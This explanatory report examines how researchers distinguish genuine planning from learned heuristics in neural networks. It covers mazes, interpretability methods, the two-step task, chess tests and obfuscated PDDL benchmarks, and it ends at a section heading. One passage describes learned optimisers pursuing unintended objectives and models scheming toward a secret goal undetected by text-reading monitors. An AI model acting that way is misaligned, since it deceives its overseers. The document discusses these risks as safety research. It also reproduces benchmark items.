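# Telling General Planning Ability Apart from Domain-Specific Heuristics in Trained Networks

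## What separates a planner from a set of learned shortcuts

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and judging them by their predicted consequences. In a planning program written by hand, the code lists the possible moves, works out where each one leads and picks the best, so a reader can see how the program chooses. A trained neural network is harder to read because no one writes down the procedure it follows. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well. If a trained network solves a puzzle that takes forty moves, it may be working out where its moves lead, or it may be applying many rules of thumb that happened to work in training.

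A heuristic, or learned shortcut, is a rule of thumb that maps features of the present situation to an action without working out the consequences. One chess heuristic is "Take any piece that your opponent has left undefended." Heuristics need not be crude, and a big network can learn many of them, so skilled play does not rule them out.

Researchers use several other terms loosely. In this report, a domain is a family of problems that share the same kinds of objects, actions and rules. Chess is a domain, and so is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Look-ahead means choosing the current move using a representation of future moves, which may cover only one line of play. Search is look-ahead that generates and compares several lines. Both need a transition model, which is whatever in the network predicts how an action changes the situation.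 General planning ability is planning that works in domains unlike those in the training data, once the system knows or has learned their rules.

Planners use heuristics too. A sequence of N decisions with K options at each has K^N possible versions, so with 30 legal moves per turn, looking six moves deep means considering 729 million lines. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, heuristic search, which uses a rule of thumb to estimate how good a position is and explores only part of the tree. Finding heuristics inside a network therefore does little to settle whether it plans, which depends on whether the network also works out the consequences of possible actions.

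### Two ways through a maze

Take a grid maze without loops. One way to solve it is to put your left hand on the wall and keep walking. All the walls join up with the outer wall, so the hand passes every corridor in the end and the walker gets out. Another way is breadth-first search: mark every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until the marks reach the exit, then trace the route back and walk it. Suppose that the training mazes are all like this, and that the score counts only exits reached. A network that has learned wall-following and a network that has learned breadth-first search will both score 100%. (The wall-follower wanders into dead ends, so the length of its route would give it away, but only to someone who measures length.)

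The two networks were equally successful in training, but they behave differently in an open room of seven by seven floor squares with a pillar on the middle square. The start is in a corner, and the goal is right beside the pillar, on the side nearer the start. The wall-follower circles the 24 squares along the outer wall forever and never reaches the goal. The search marks the goal as five steps away and walks there.

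Passing the pillar test does not prove that a network plans, though. *Algorithms for maze searching* (LaValle, 2020) describes a rule by the computer scientists Blum and Kozen that extends wall-following to every grid maze. The robot tracks how far north of its start it is and counts its left and right turns. It uses these counts to identify one particular corner on the boundary of each obstacle, then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that corner. These imaginary walls join the pillars to the outer wall. With some zigzagging to cover the open floor, the robot visits every square using very little memory, without building a map or comparing routes. A network that had learned this rule would pass the pillar test and solve any other grid maze, so a harder maze can rule out particular shortcuts but not shortcuts in general. LaValle comments that Blum and Kozen were the planner here, because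 they did the thinking in advance and left a rule that needs none. Training could likewise produce a network that follows such a rule without planning.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when it would. They treat the matter as a budget. Training has an amount of optimisation P to spend, and the environment comes in N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend f(x) on building a network that does an amount x of searching for itself at run time, and spread the rest over tuning shortcuts for each instance. Each instance then receives

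(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose training takes 10 units of effort to build each unit of run-time search, and that effort could otherwise go to tuning shortcuts. With a single instance, adding a unit of search loses 10 units of tuning and gains 1, so shortcuts work better. With 100 instances, the tuning would have been divided among them, so each loses only 0.1 and gains 1, and search works better. Diverse environments should therefore favour search. The model's inventors acknowledge that it is a toy model, and they also note that penalising computing time during training pushes the other way, because it favours working out the shortcuts beforehand.

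The distinction matters for AI safety because a network that searches for plans may pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not qualify, since a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything. If training produces an optimiser, the network may carry out powerful optimisation that its developers never intended, and its internal objective may differ from the one they trained it on. They give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors, or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things and plans well, then in mazes with blue doors and red furniture it may competently find its way to the furniture. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna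 and Ameisen, 2026) raises a further concern about language models, which is that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme, working towards a secret goal undetected by monitors that read its text.

### Conditions for calling a network a planner

Textbook definitions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually say that a planner consults an explicit model of its world. That would settle the question by definition for any agent that comes out of model-free training, in which developers supply no explicit transition model and no planning procedure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to study exactly such an agent, so they dropped the requirement and kept three conditions:

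- The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method.
- The plans influence what it does.

They point out that this is close to what classical AI and neuroscience already mean by planning. The conditions exclude a network that accurately forecasts its own next ten moves if the forecast has no effect on them, because no plan guides the network. They also exclude a network that follows a single memorised route, which has a plan and acts on it but evaluates nothing. Evaluation is probably the hardest of the three conditions to demonstrate. Bush and colleagues' most direct evidence for it in their Sokoban agent is a set of examples in which the agent drops an unworkable route for a better one.

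The conditions look different for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hanna and Ameisen ask about latent planning, which happens in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing its input) and never appears in the text. They require forward planning, where an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later, and backward planning, where the same representation shapes the text in between so that the word will fit. For example, the natural continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". A model that already represents *accountant* and for that reason writes "an" instead of "a" meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent *Austin* as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing the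 name. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning.

The two sets of conditions test for different things. A model that settles on *accountant* at once and adjusts the article to match meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without considering any other word, so their test is for look-ahead more than search. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, require the agent to evaluate its plans. The claim that a network plans is therefore weaker in some of the language-model literature than in the work on games.

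### Planning here, planning elsewhere, and planning by one mechanism

Even with the conditions fixed, people often run together three claims:

- The network plans in this domain.
- It can plan in domains that its training did not include.
- The same mechanism does the work in each domain.

A program that plans in only one domain is easy to build. A breadth-first search with the four grid moves coded into it can plan a path through any grid maze, but it can't solve a sliding-tile puzzle because it doesn't have that puzzle's moves to search over. A network could likewise have its knowledge of chess so mixed up with its search that neither works without the other.

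Planning in new domains doesn't imply a single mechanism either. A program could accept the rules of any puzzle and choose between two separate routines, one that searches forward from the start and one that works backward from the goal. It would plan in puzzles its author never saw, yet you could delete one routine and the other would still work. Real networks may be even less unified. Bush and colleagues suspect that their agent uses different mechanisms for its own path and for the routes of the boxes, all within Sokoban, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the language models they studied pick up planning task by task.

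These claims also don't imply one another. A network trained on both chess and Sokoban might use one search routine for both and fail at everything else. A mechanism shared by two familiar domains is interesting, but it isn't evidence of general planning ability until someone tests the network on a third.

Testing a third domain introduces the main confound in this subject. A planner needs a transition model as well as a way of using it, and in a new domain it may lack the transition model. Suppose the breadth-first searcher is in a building with one-way doors, but its code treats every door as two-way. It will search correctly, but because its transition model is wrong, it will walk into a room it cannot leave and look from the outside like a system that never plans ahead.

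Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. In the two-step task, which Kuperwajs and colleagues review, a person makes two choices in a row for money. Each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. If an occasional transition leads to a win, someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will make the same first choice again, while someone who plans will switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning stage more often. But some researchers have argued that apparent habit in this task may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works, and others that apparent planning may be a sophisticated kind of habit.

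A system that fails to plan in a new domain may not know the domain's rules. Researchers can test this separately by asking it what a single move will do, in many positions, before asking it for a sequence. If it predicts single moves correctly but still fails at sequences, poor planning becomes a more likely explanation. It isn't the only one, since a network might answer questions about a rule but fail to use that knowledge when it acts. Success in a new domain also needs checking, because a shortcut such as "move towards the goal" can carry over from an old domain.

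### In the network, on the page or in a program

In current language models, it also matters whether planning happens in written intermediate steps or within a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. Computation within a forward pass has to fit into a fixed number of layers, though some game-playing networks get more room by looping. Bush and colleagues' agent, for example, performs three rounds of computation per move and carries its internal state forward. Planning within a forward pass is the hardest kind to observe, which is largely why the methods in the rest of this section exist.

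A model that reasons in writing can try a sequence of moves, find that it fails and go back. Each forward pass then needs to supply only a small step, and the text serves as memory. Success shows that the model can plan when it writes out its reasoning, but not that it could plan without writing. A good written plan is also weak evidence about what happens inside any single forward pass.

A model can also solve a planning problem by writing a program. Asked for a route through a large maze, it may write and run twenty lines of breadth-first search, and the program then does all the comparing of routes. Recognising the problem and stating its rules correctly is still valuable, but it is modelling, and a test that allows code mostly measures modelling. Someone who wants to know whether a network can search should find out which of these methods it used before counting its successes.

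### Reading and editing activations

Studies of network internals rely mostly on four methods. Researchers disagree about how far to trust them, but broadly agree on what each can prove.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information, such as the square where a box will end up, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The sequence is so predictable that a probe could probably read off many coming tokens, even though the model isn't planning. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw Sokoban board and checked that it did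 much worse.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes copying from an intact run into a corrupted one as a test of whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. In its example, a neuron needs two signals, one for "Nobel" and one for "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone repairs the output, but restoring only one of the signals does not. Corrupting the neuron or either signal breaks the output.

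Patching one site at a time can therefore miss what several sites do together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much it misses for idealised connections. For the simplest type of connection and a class of interactions up to the third degree, single-site patching misses 30.0% of that class's dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. This is a particular problem for studying planning, because a search has to combine a position, a move and an estimate of the result.

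Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. If the behaviour gets worse, the network needed that component on those inputs, though perhaps for something more basic than planning. If nothing changes, the component may still matter, because networks often have a second pathway that does the same job. Barez and colleagues report that the sets of components researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

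Steering pushes a network's activations in a chosen direction, usually by adding a vector to them, to test whether behaviour shifts as predicted. If it does, the representation has a causal influence on behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit of all such interventions. An intervention can show that a change alters behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism or that the effect will hold in new conditions. To study planning, researchers can edit the network's representation of where it will go later and check whether its current action changes. A network following a stored route would respond to this edit just as a planner would, so steering can show that a plan guides action but gives little evidence about whether the network compared that plan with another.

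## What behaviour within one domain can show

Unlike probing and steering, a behavioural test requires only the subject's choices, not access to a network's activations, so researchers can run one on people, animals and commercial language models whose internals are secret. They look for a situation in which a planner and a particular shortcut would choose differently. The pillar in the maze created such a situation for breadth-first search and wall-following. One of the best-known tests of this kind comes from psychology, and its history shows how an improved shortcut can pass a test that a simple one fails.

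### A reward that follows a rare transition

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task to separate planning from habit. People make two choices in a row for a reward. If the first choice is between up and down, up leads to a left-hand stage with probability 0.7 and to a right-hand stage with probability 0.3, and down does the reverse. The chances of winning drift at random from trial to trial, so a player has to keep learning (*Active inference and the two-step task*).

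Suppose someone chooses up, lands on the right by the 30% route, and wins. A habit learner now favours up, while a planner shifts towards down. If the left and right stages are worth L and R, then up is worth 0.7L + 0.3R and down is worth 0.3L + 0.7R. Up's advantage is therefore 0.4(L − R), which shrinks when the win raises the planner's estimate of R. After a common transition, both would repeat a winning choice, so it takes rare transitions to tell them apart.

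Daw and colleagues found that both planning and habit learning influenced people's choices. Brain scans showed that a signal in the ventral striatum also reflected both, though the researchers had expected it to reflect habit learning alone. A person who shows little of the planner's pattern may still be able to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated the original task in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* and found that planning earned no more than habit, so a capable planner has little reason to make the effort.

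The opposite mistake, taking a habit learner for a planner, is more of a problem here. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that under certain conditions a habit learner can "masquerade" as a planner if it has a richer description of the situation. The simple habit learner sees the same two options on every trial. If it also tracks which side has given more rewards lately, it can learn the habits of choosing up when that side is the left and down when it is the right. A win on the right after a rare transition suggests that the right is now the better side, so the learner switches to down, as the planner does, but without ever using the transition probabilities to choose.

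*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an animal version of the task that prevents this trick by occasionally reversing the transition probabilities. Once up usually leads to the right, the two old habits give the wrong answer. This rules out fixed habits tied to where the rewards are, but not a learner that also tracks which transitions are currently more likely and has four habits instead of two.

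Long training makes such habits more likely. A distracting second task normally disrupts planning in people, but the same work cites a finding that extensive practice makes their planning-like choices resistant to this disruption. A network trained on millions of games has had far more practice than any person in a laboratory, so choices that look like planning in a familiar domain are weak evidence that it plans.

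### Solutions prepared in advance

A system may also have done some planning earlier and stored the result. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) propose in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* that people do this all the time, and call their version Multitask Preplay. For example, someone looking for a coffee shop passes near a grocery. Later, while replaying the trip in memory, the person imagines going on to the grocery instead and stores predictions of which turns lead there. When the person next needs groceries, they can use the stored predictions to find the route with little further thought.

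To separate this from planning on the spot, Carvalho and colleagues measured which paths people took and how long they hesitated. In each of their grid-maze experiments, 100 people learned routes to some objects and then had to reach a new one. In one experiment, a shortcut opened before the test. Extending the old route took 61 steps and 20 turns, while the shortcut route took 55 steps and 17 turns. Someone planning afresh should usually find the shorter route, but people partly reused the old one 62.8% of the time. Breadth-first search never reused it, depth-first search (which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another) reused it 39% of the time, and the Multitask Preplay algorithm reused it 99.5% of the time. Algorithms that store predictions only from routes already travelled rarely reached the new object. Carvalho and colleagues take these results as support for Preplay,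 though the human figure is closer to that of depth-first search.

The response times are harder to explain by planning on the spot. In another experiment, people started either at a familiar point 56 steps from the new object or at an unfamiliar point 44 steps away. Planning the longer route should take longer, yet people typically hesitated about 6% longer at the unfamiliar point. When the routes were equally long and the familiar point was where the new route left the old one, the difference grew to 12–19%. The difference appeared even when people had not known during training which object they would have to find. But recognising a place might be enough to speed up a first move, and Carvalho and colleagues call their evidence indirect. They also note that people may reuse old paths because unknown ones seem risky.

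Training acts as preplay for a trained network. It can store good moves for situations the network later meets, so the network has nothing to work out at the time. Researchers can't detect this from response times in a network that passes each input once through a fixed number of layers, because every move takes the same amount of computation. They can, however, give a looping network extra time before it moves, as they have done in Sokoban. They can also test any network for path reuse by opening a shortcut and seeing whether the network takes it.

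### A theorem about agents that can pursue many goals

The tests described so far look for a telltale choice. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result about any agent that is good enough at enough goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent can be anything that takes a goal and the history so far and returns a definite action.

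A goal here is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charger", or a set of such sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The theorem requires no particular architecture or training method.

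The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and watching which option it goes for. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and that an experimenter wants to learn this number from the agent's behaviour alone. The experimenter offers two ways to succeed, both of which involve returning to the door and pushing it 100 times:

- Start by raising the left arm, and have the door open at most r times.
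- Start by raising the right arm, and have it open more than r times.

The agent cannot influence the door, so all it can do is pick the likelier option, and its first action reveals which one it picked. If r is 50, it should raise its right arm, and if r is 90, its left. As the experimenter raises r step by step, a perfect agent switches arms at 70, the median number of openings. The experimenter has now read the probability off the agent's choices. An imperfect agent switches somewhere nearby, which gives a range. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields a full transition model, and for each true probability P the estimate P̂ satisfies

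|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, the error is at most 0.20 for an agent with no failures at depth 11, and at most 0.065 for one with no failures at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for failures, since the bound is also 0.065 for an agent with a failure rate of 90% at depth 1,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is more than four times the transition's probability.

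Richens and colleagues also proved that no such result holds for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can perform perfectly even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

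An agent that handles many long goals well in some environment must therefore have learned how that environment works, even if its developers never gave it a transition model. No collection of shortcuts can perform that well without containing this information. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They also suggest that safety researchers could use the procedure to extract a predictive model from a capable agent without access to its internals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

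None of this shows that the agent searches. An agent could instead look up its actions in a gigantic table that lists the best action for every history and goal, filled in by someone with a perfect transition model and unlimited time. The either-or questions would recover the door's 70% from this agent just as they would from a planner, because the procedure uses only the agent's choices and both agents make the same ones. But looking up an entry doesn't involve comparing courses of action. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A real network is much too small to hold such a table, so it must compress the information somehow. Storing a transition model and planning with it would be one efficient way to do that, but the theorem doesn't establish that any agent does so.

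The theorem concerns new goals in one environment, so it does not show whether an agent can plan in a new domain. The proof also requires an agent that accepts many goals, so it does not cover a chess network that can only try to win.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

Another kind of test changes the problem but keeps the rules, and researchers have done this with larger mazes, closed roads and unusual chess positions. A system that works out the consequences of its actions should still perform well, because its actions have the same effects as before, while a shortcut tied to familiar situations should fail.

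In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues built such a test from taxi trips in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real trips and generated turn-by-turn directions between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering. The networks performed very well, and the first produced the shortest route 97% of the time on pairs of places it had not seen in training.

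Vafa and colleagues then forced detours on the networks. They replaced each of the network's turns, with a set probability, with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of trips that the networks still completed with legal turns.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
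| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The test identifies networks that have learned how good routes continue but can't return to a good route after a detour. The two networks trained on shortest routes failed this way. A planner with an accurate map would have planned a new route from wherever each detour left it.

Even the wandering network, which did much better, seemed to lack a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues tested it on pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The network allowed the same continuations after both routes only about half the time. When they reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets.

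A year later, some of the same researchers broadened the criticism in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, and it did so accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the gravitational force at points along an orbit. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict the force from a few examples. Theirs produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each slice of the data. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by what was on the board. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned task-specific heuristics.

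In 2026 other researchers revised both findings. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit failure largely to how the network received its data. The original set-up had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates, added noise in training and let the network see only the last few positions, it did learn to represent Newtonian forces, so the failure was not a general limit of transformers.

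Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi study's wandering network and found an accurate map of Manhattan inside it. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. In 200 test cases, they changed that position to a different intersection next to the destination, and in 93% of them the network chose the correct turn from the new position. Its mistakes came from losing track of where the taxi was. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, and late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the true position weakens and a wrong one can replace it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on the harshest detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

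The test was partly to blame, because the trips used to reconstruct the map had a typical distance of 32 moves, while the wandering network had trained on rides that began about nine moves from their goal. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had already noticed this problem and kept their test trips within the range of the training data, so that a failure to plan far ahead would not be mistaken for a bad map.

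This defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably at only 12.7% of intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other, so the original conclusion about them stands.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the wandering network uses its good map to pick turns by combining two signals, one for which turns are legal at the current intersection and one for the compass bearing of the destination. When they removed the compass signal, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places. "Take a legal street that points towards the goal" is a heuristic. Following it requires knowing where the taxi is and where the goal lies, but not what happens after the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues did not test for look-ahead and cannot rule it out, but the compass signal is enough to explain much of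 the network's success with detours. The detour test therefore rules out memorised routes, but a network can pass it without planning.

### Chess positions that games do not reach

Heading toward the destination works in Manhattan because most streets lead roughly where they point. Chess has no such simple guide, since a good move often looks bad until the reply, so unusual chess positions could be a better test of planning. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. The training data were about 525 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move, and the network produced its move after one forward pass. Before training, the researchers removed every position with more pieces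 of a kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

The network had learned the rules well. It chose a legal move every time in familiar positions and 96% to 99.6% of the time in most kinds of unfamiliar ones. Even in artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, so it could not have been relying on a memorised list of positions and their moves. It also showed some grasp of consequences one move deep. A player may not move a pinned piece (one that shields its own king) if that exposes the king to attack. The network made an illegal move in only four of the 342 puzzle positions that had unfamiliar material and a pinned piece.

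Good play carried over less evenly. In puzzles, where one line of moves is clearly best, the network found the whole solution 58.8% of the time with normal material and 54.7% with abnormal material. In the positions with many knights, it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. The small drop on puzzles is not very impressive, because the abnormal puzzles were still quite ordinary positions with an extra queen or an odd bishop. A pattern such as "this knight can attack king and queen at once" works just as well in those positions.

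Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The opponents were five weakened versions of Stockfish or, in Horde, of a related program. The network came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, where it won 31 of its 250 games as White. But against people and programs on the chess site Lichess, it earned similar ratings in Chess960 (1571) and standard chess (1550). The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides, while Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position.

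The drop against Stockfish fits a network that relies on heuristics, but also a planner. Planners use rules of thumb too, and a planner tuned on standard chess will misjudge a board full of pawns. In Horde, the network also received no information that the aim had changed. Results like these can show that the opening book doesn't account for all of the network's skill, and that much of that skill depends on familiar patterns. They can't show whether the network looks ahead in the positions it plays well. Studies of Leela, another chess network, have looked for evidence of lookahead in its activations.

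Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, ran a similar test on general-purpose language models. Outsiders don't know exactly what these models trained on, so they estimated how familiar a position would be to the models. They made three sets of 500 positions. The known positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The near positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the random positions, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

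They scored each move by the value it gave away, in hundredths of a pawn as judged by Stockfish, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average losses for the more recent models. (The values for GPT-5 follow partly from percentage changes that the paper reports.)

| Model | Known | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
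| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar. Leela, which the researchers used as a comparison, lost at most 54 on average in any of the three sets and never made an illegal move. Recalling opening theory would explain the good scores on known positions, but it doesn't help in the other two sets. In the random positions, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort did no better than chance, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only its legal moves.

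But much of this failure comes before any planning. Gemini's moves were illegal in 0.2% of known positions and 51.6% of random ones. Claude's were illegal in 2.2% and 72%, though a limit on answer length cut off 200 of its 500 answers on random positions, and without those the second figure is 54.3%. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. The illegal moves are good evidence of that, but a model that misreads the board or misapplies the rules has a faulty transition model, which no amount of search would correct. The models received each position as a line of text, and the researchers did not test whether another format would help. They suggest giving models the full list of legal moves, which would separate knowing the rules from choosing well.

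The effect of written reasoning can be interpreted in more than one way. With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for a known position and 17,000 for a random one. Each thousand tokens cut its loss by 22.5% in known positions but only 3.8% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But in absolute terms, reasoning reduced the loss by about 40 points per move in known positions and almost 550 in random ones, where there was least to remember. A player that really searched would also need to write more when no familiar pattern narrowed the options. The token counts are therefore about as consistent with clumsy search as with a failure to recall anything useful.

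These scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, and the researchers tested only GPT-5 above the lowest reasoning setting. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut its average loss in random positions by 65%, compared with its 6% improvement over GPT-4o, the previous generation in the study. A model's score on unfamiliar positions thus depends heavily on how much it can reason in writing.

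## Planning problems with their names removed

Random chess positions are unfamiliar arrangements of familiar pieces, played under the usual rules. Researchers can also leave a problem unchanged and replace the words that describe it. They call this obfuscation and usually do it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that planning researchers have used since 1998.

A PDDL problem consists of a domain file and a task file. The domain file lists the predicates, which are properties and relations such as one block being on another, and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can occur, and effects, which state what becomes true and what stops being true. The task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and the program VAL can check any proposed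 plan by stepping through it.

In the domain Blocksworld, a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions: pick-up (from the table), put-down, stack and unstack. Suppose a blue block is on top of an orange one and the goal is the reverse. In PDDL, the rule for unstacking and the task look like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
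  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))

(:objects blue orange)
(:init (on blue orange) (on-table orange) (clear blue) (hand-empty))
(:goal (on orange blue))
```

Here is the same problem with arbitrary names:

```
(:action xq4
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (r7b ?x ?y) (m2k ?x) (t9))
  :effect (and (w3d ?x) (m2k ?y) (not (r7b ?x ?y))
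               (not (m2k ?x)) (not (t9))))

(:objects o1 o2)
(:init (r7b o1 o2) (j5 o2) (m2k o1) (t9))
(:goal (r7b o2 o1))
```

The shortest plan has four steps: unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick orange up, and stack orange on blue. If the other three actions are named `v8`, `p6` and `n0`, the plan becomes `(xq4 o1 o2)`, `(v8 o1)`, `(p6 o2)`, `(n0 o2 o1)`.

A classical planner is a hand-written search program that reads PDDL. It checks whether the labels in an action's preconditions match those in the current state, applies the action's effects if they do, and repeats. Renaming everything consistently preserves every match, so the planner does essentially the same search. Drew McDermott, one of PDDL's designers, put disguised domains into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the entrants worked from the rules they were given.

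A language model has also been trained on a lot of text about blocks, hands and tables, and the familiar words may suggest a sensible next step regardless of the listed preconditions. Since both versions have the same states and solutions, a lower score on the renamed one must come from the change of wording, and the size of the drop measures how much the model relied on familiar words. That reliance isn't always a shortcut, because meaningful names also make it easier to keep track of the state. Even a person planning strictly from the rules would make more mistakes with `r7b` than with `on`.

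### The case that language models could not plan

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of tests for language models based on Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain called Logistics. In some tests the model must produce a plan, and in others it must judge whether a given plan will work or replan after an unexpected change. Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known obfuscated version, replaces Blocksworld's terms with real words that have misleading meanings. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony".

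Early models did badly on Mystery Blocksworld. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 with ordinary names, one with misleading words and none with random strings. Of 50 people who each tried one of the ordinary problems, 39 solved it. When GPT-4 received error reports from VAL, a plan validator, and could try again up to 15 times, it corrected 41 of 50 failed ordinary problems but only five of 50 Mystery ones. The researchers concluded that the models' occasional successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

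Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalized this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, arguing that language models cannot plan by themselves but can supply rough knowledge and candidate plans to a larger system in which a separate program checks every plan. The 2023 results are strong evidence that GPT-4 was not working from the stated rules, but they don't show whether the same is true of models later trained to reason at length.

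### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

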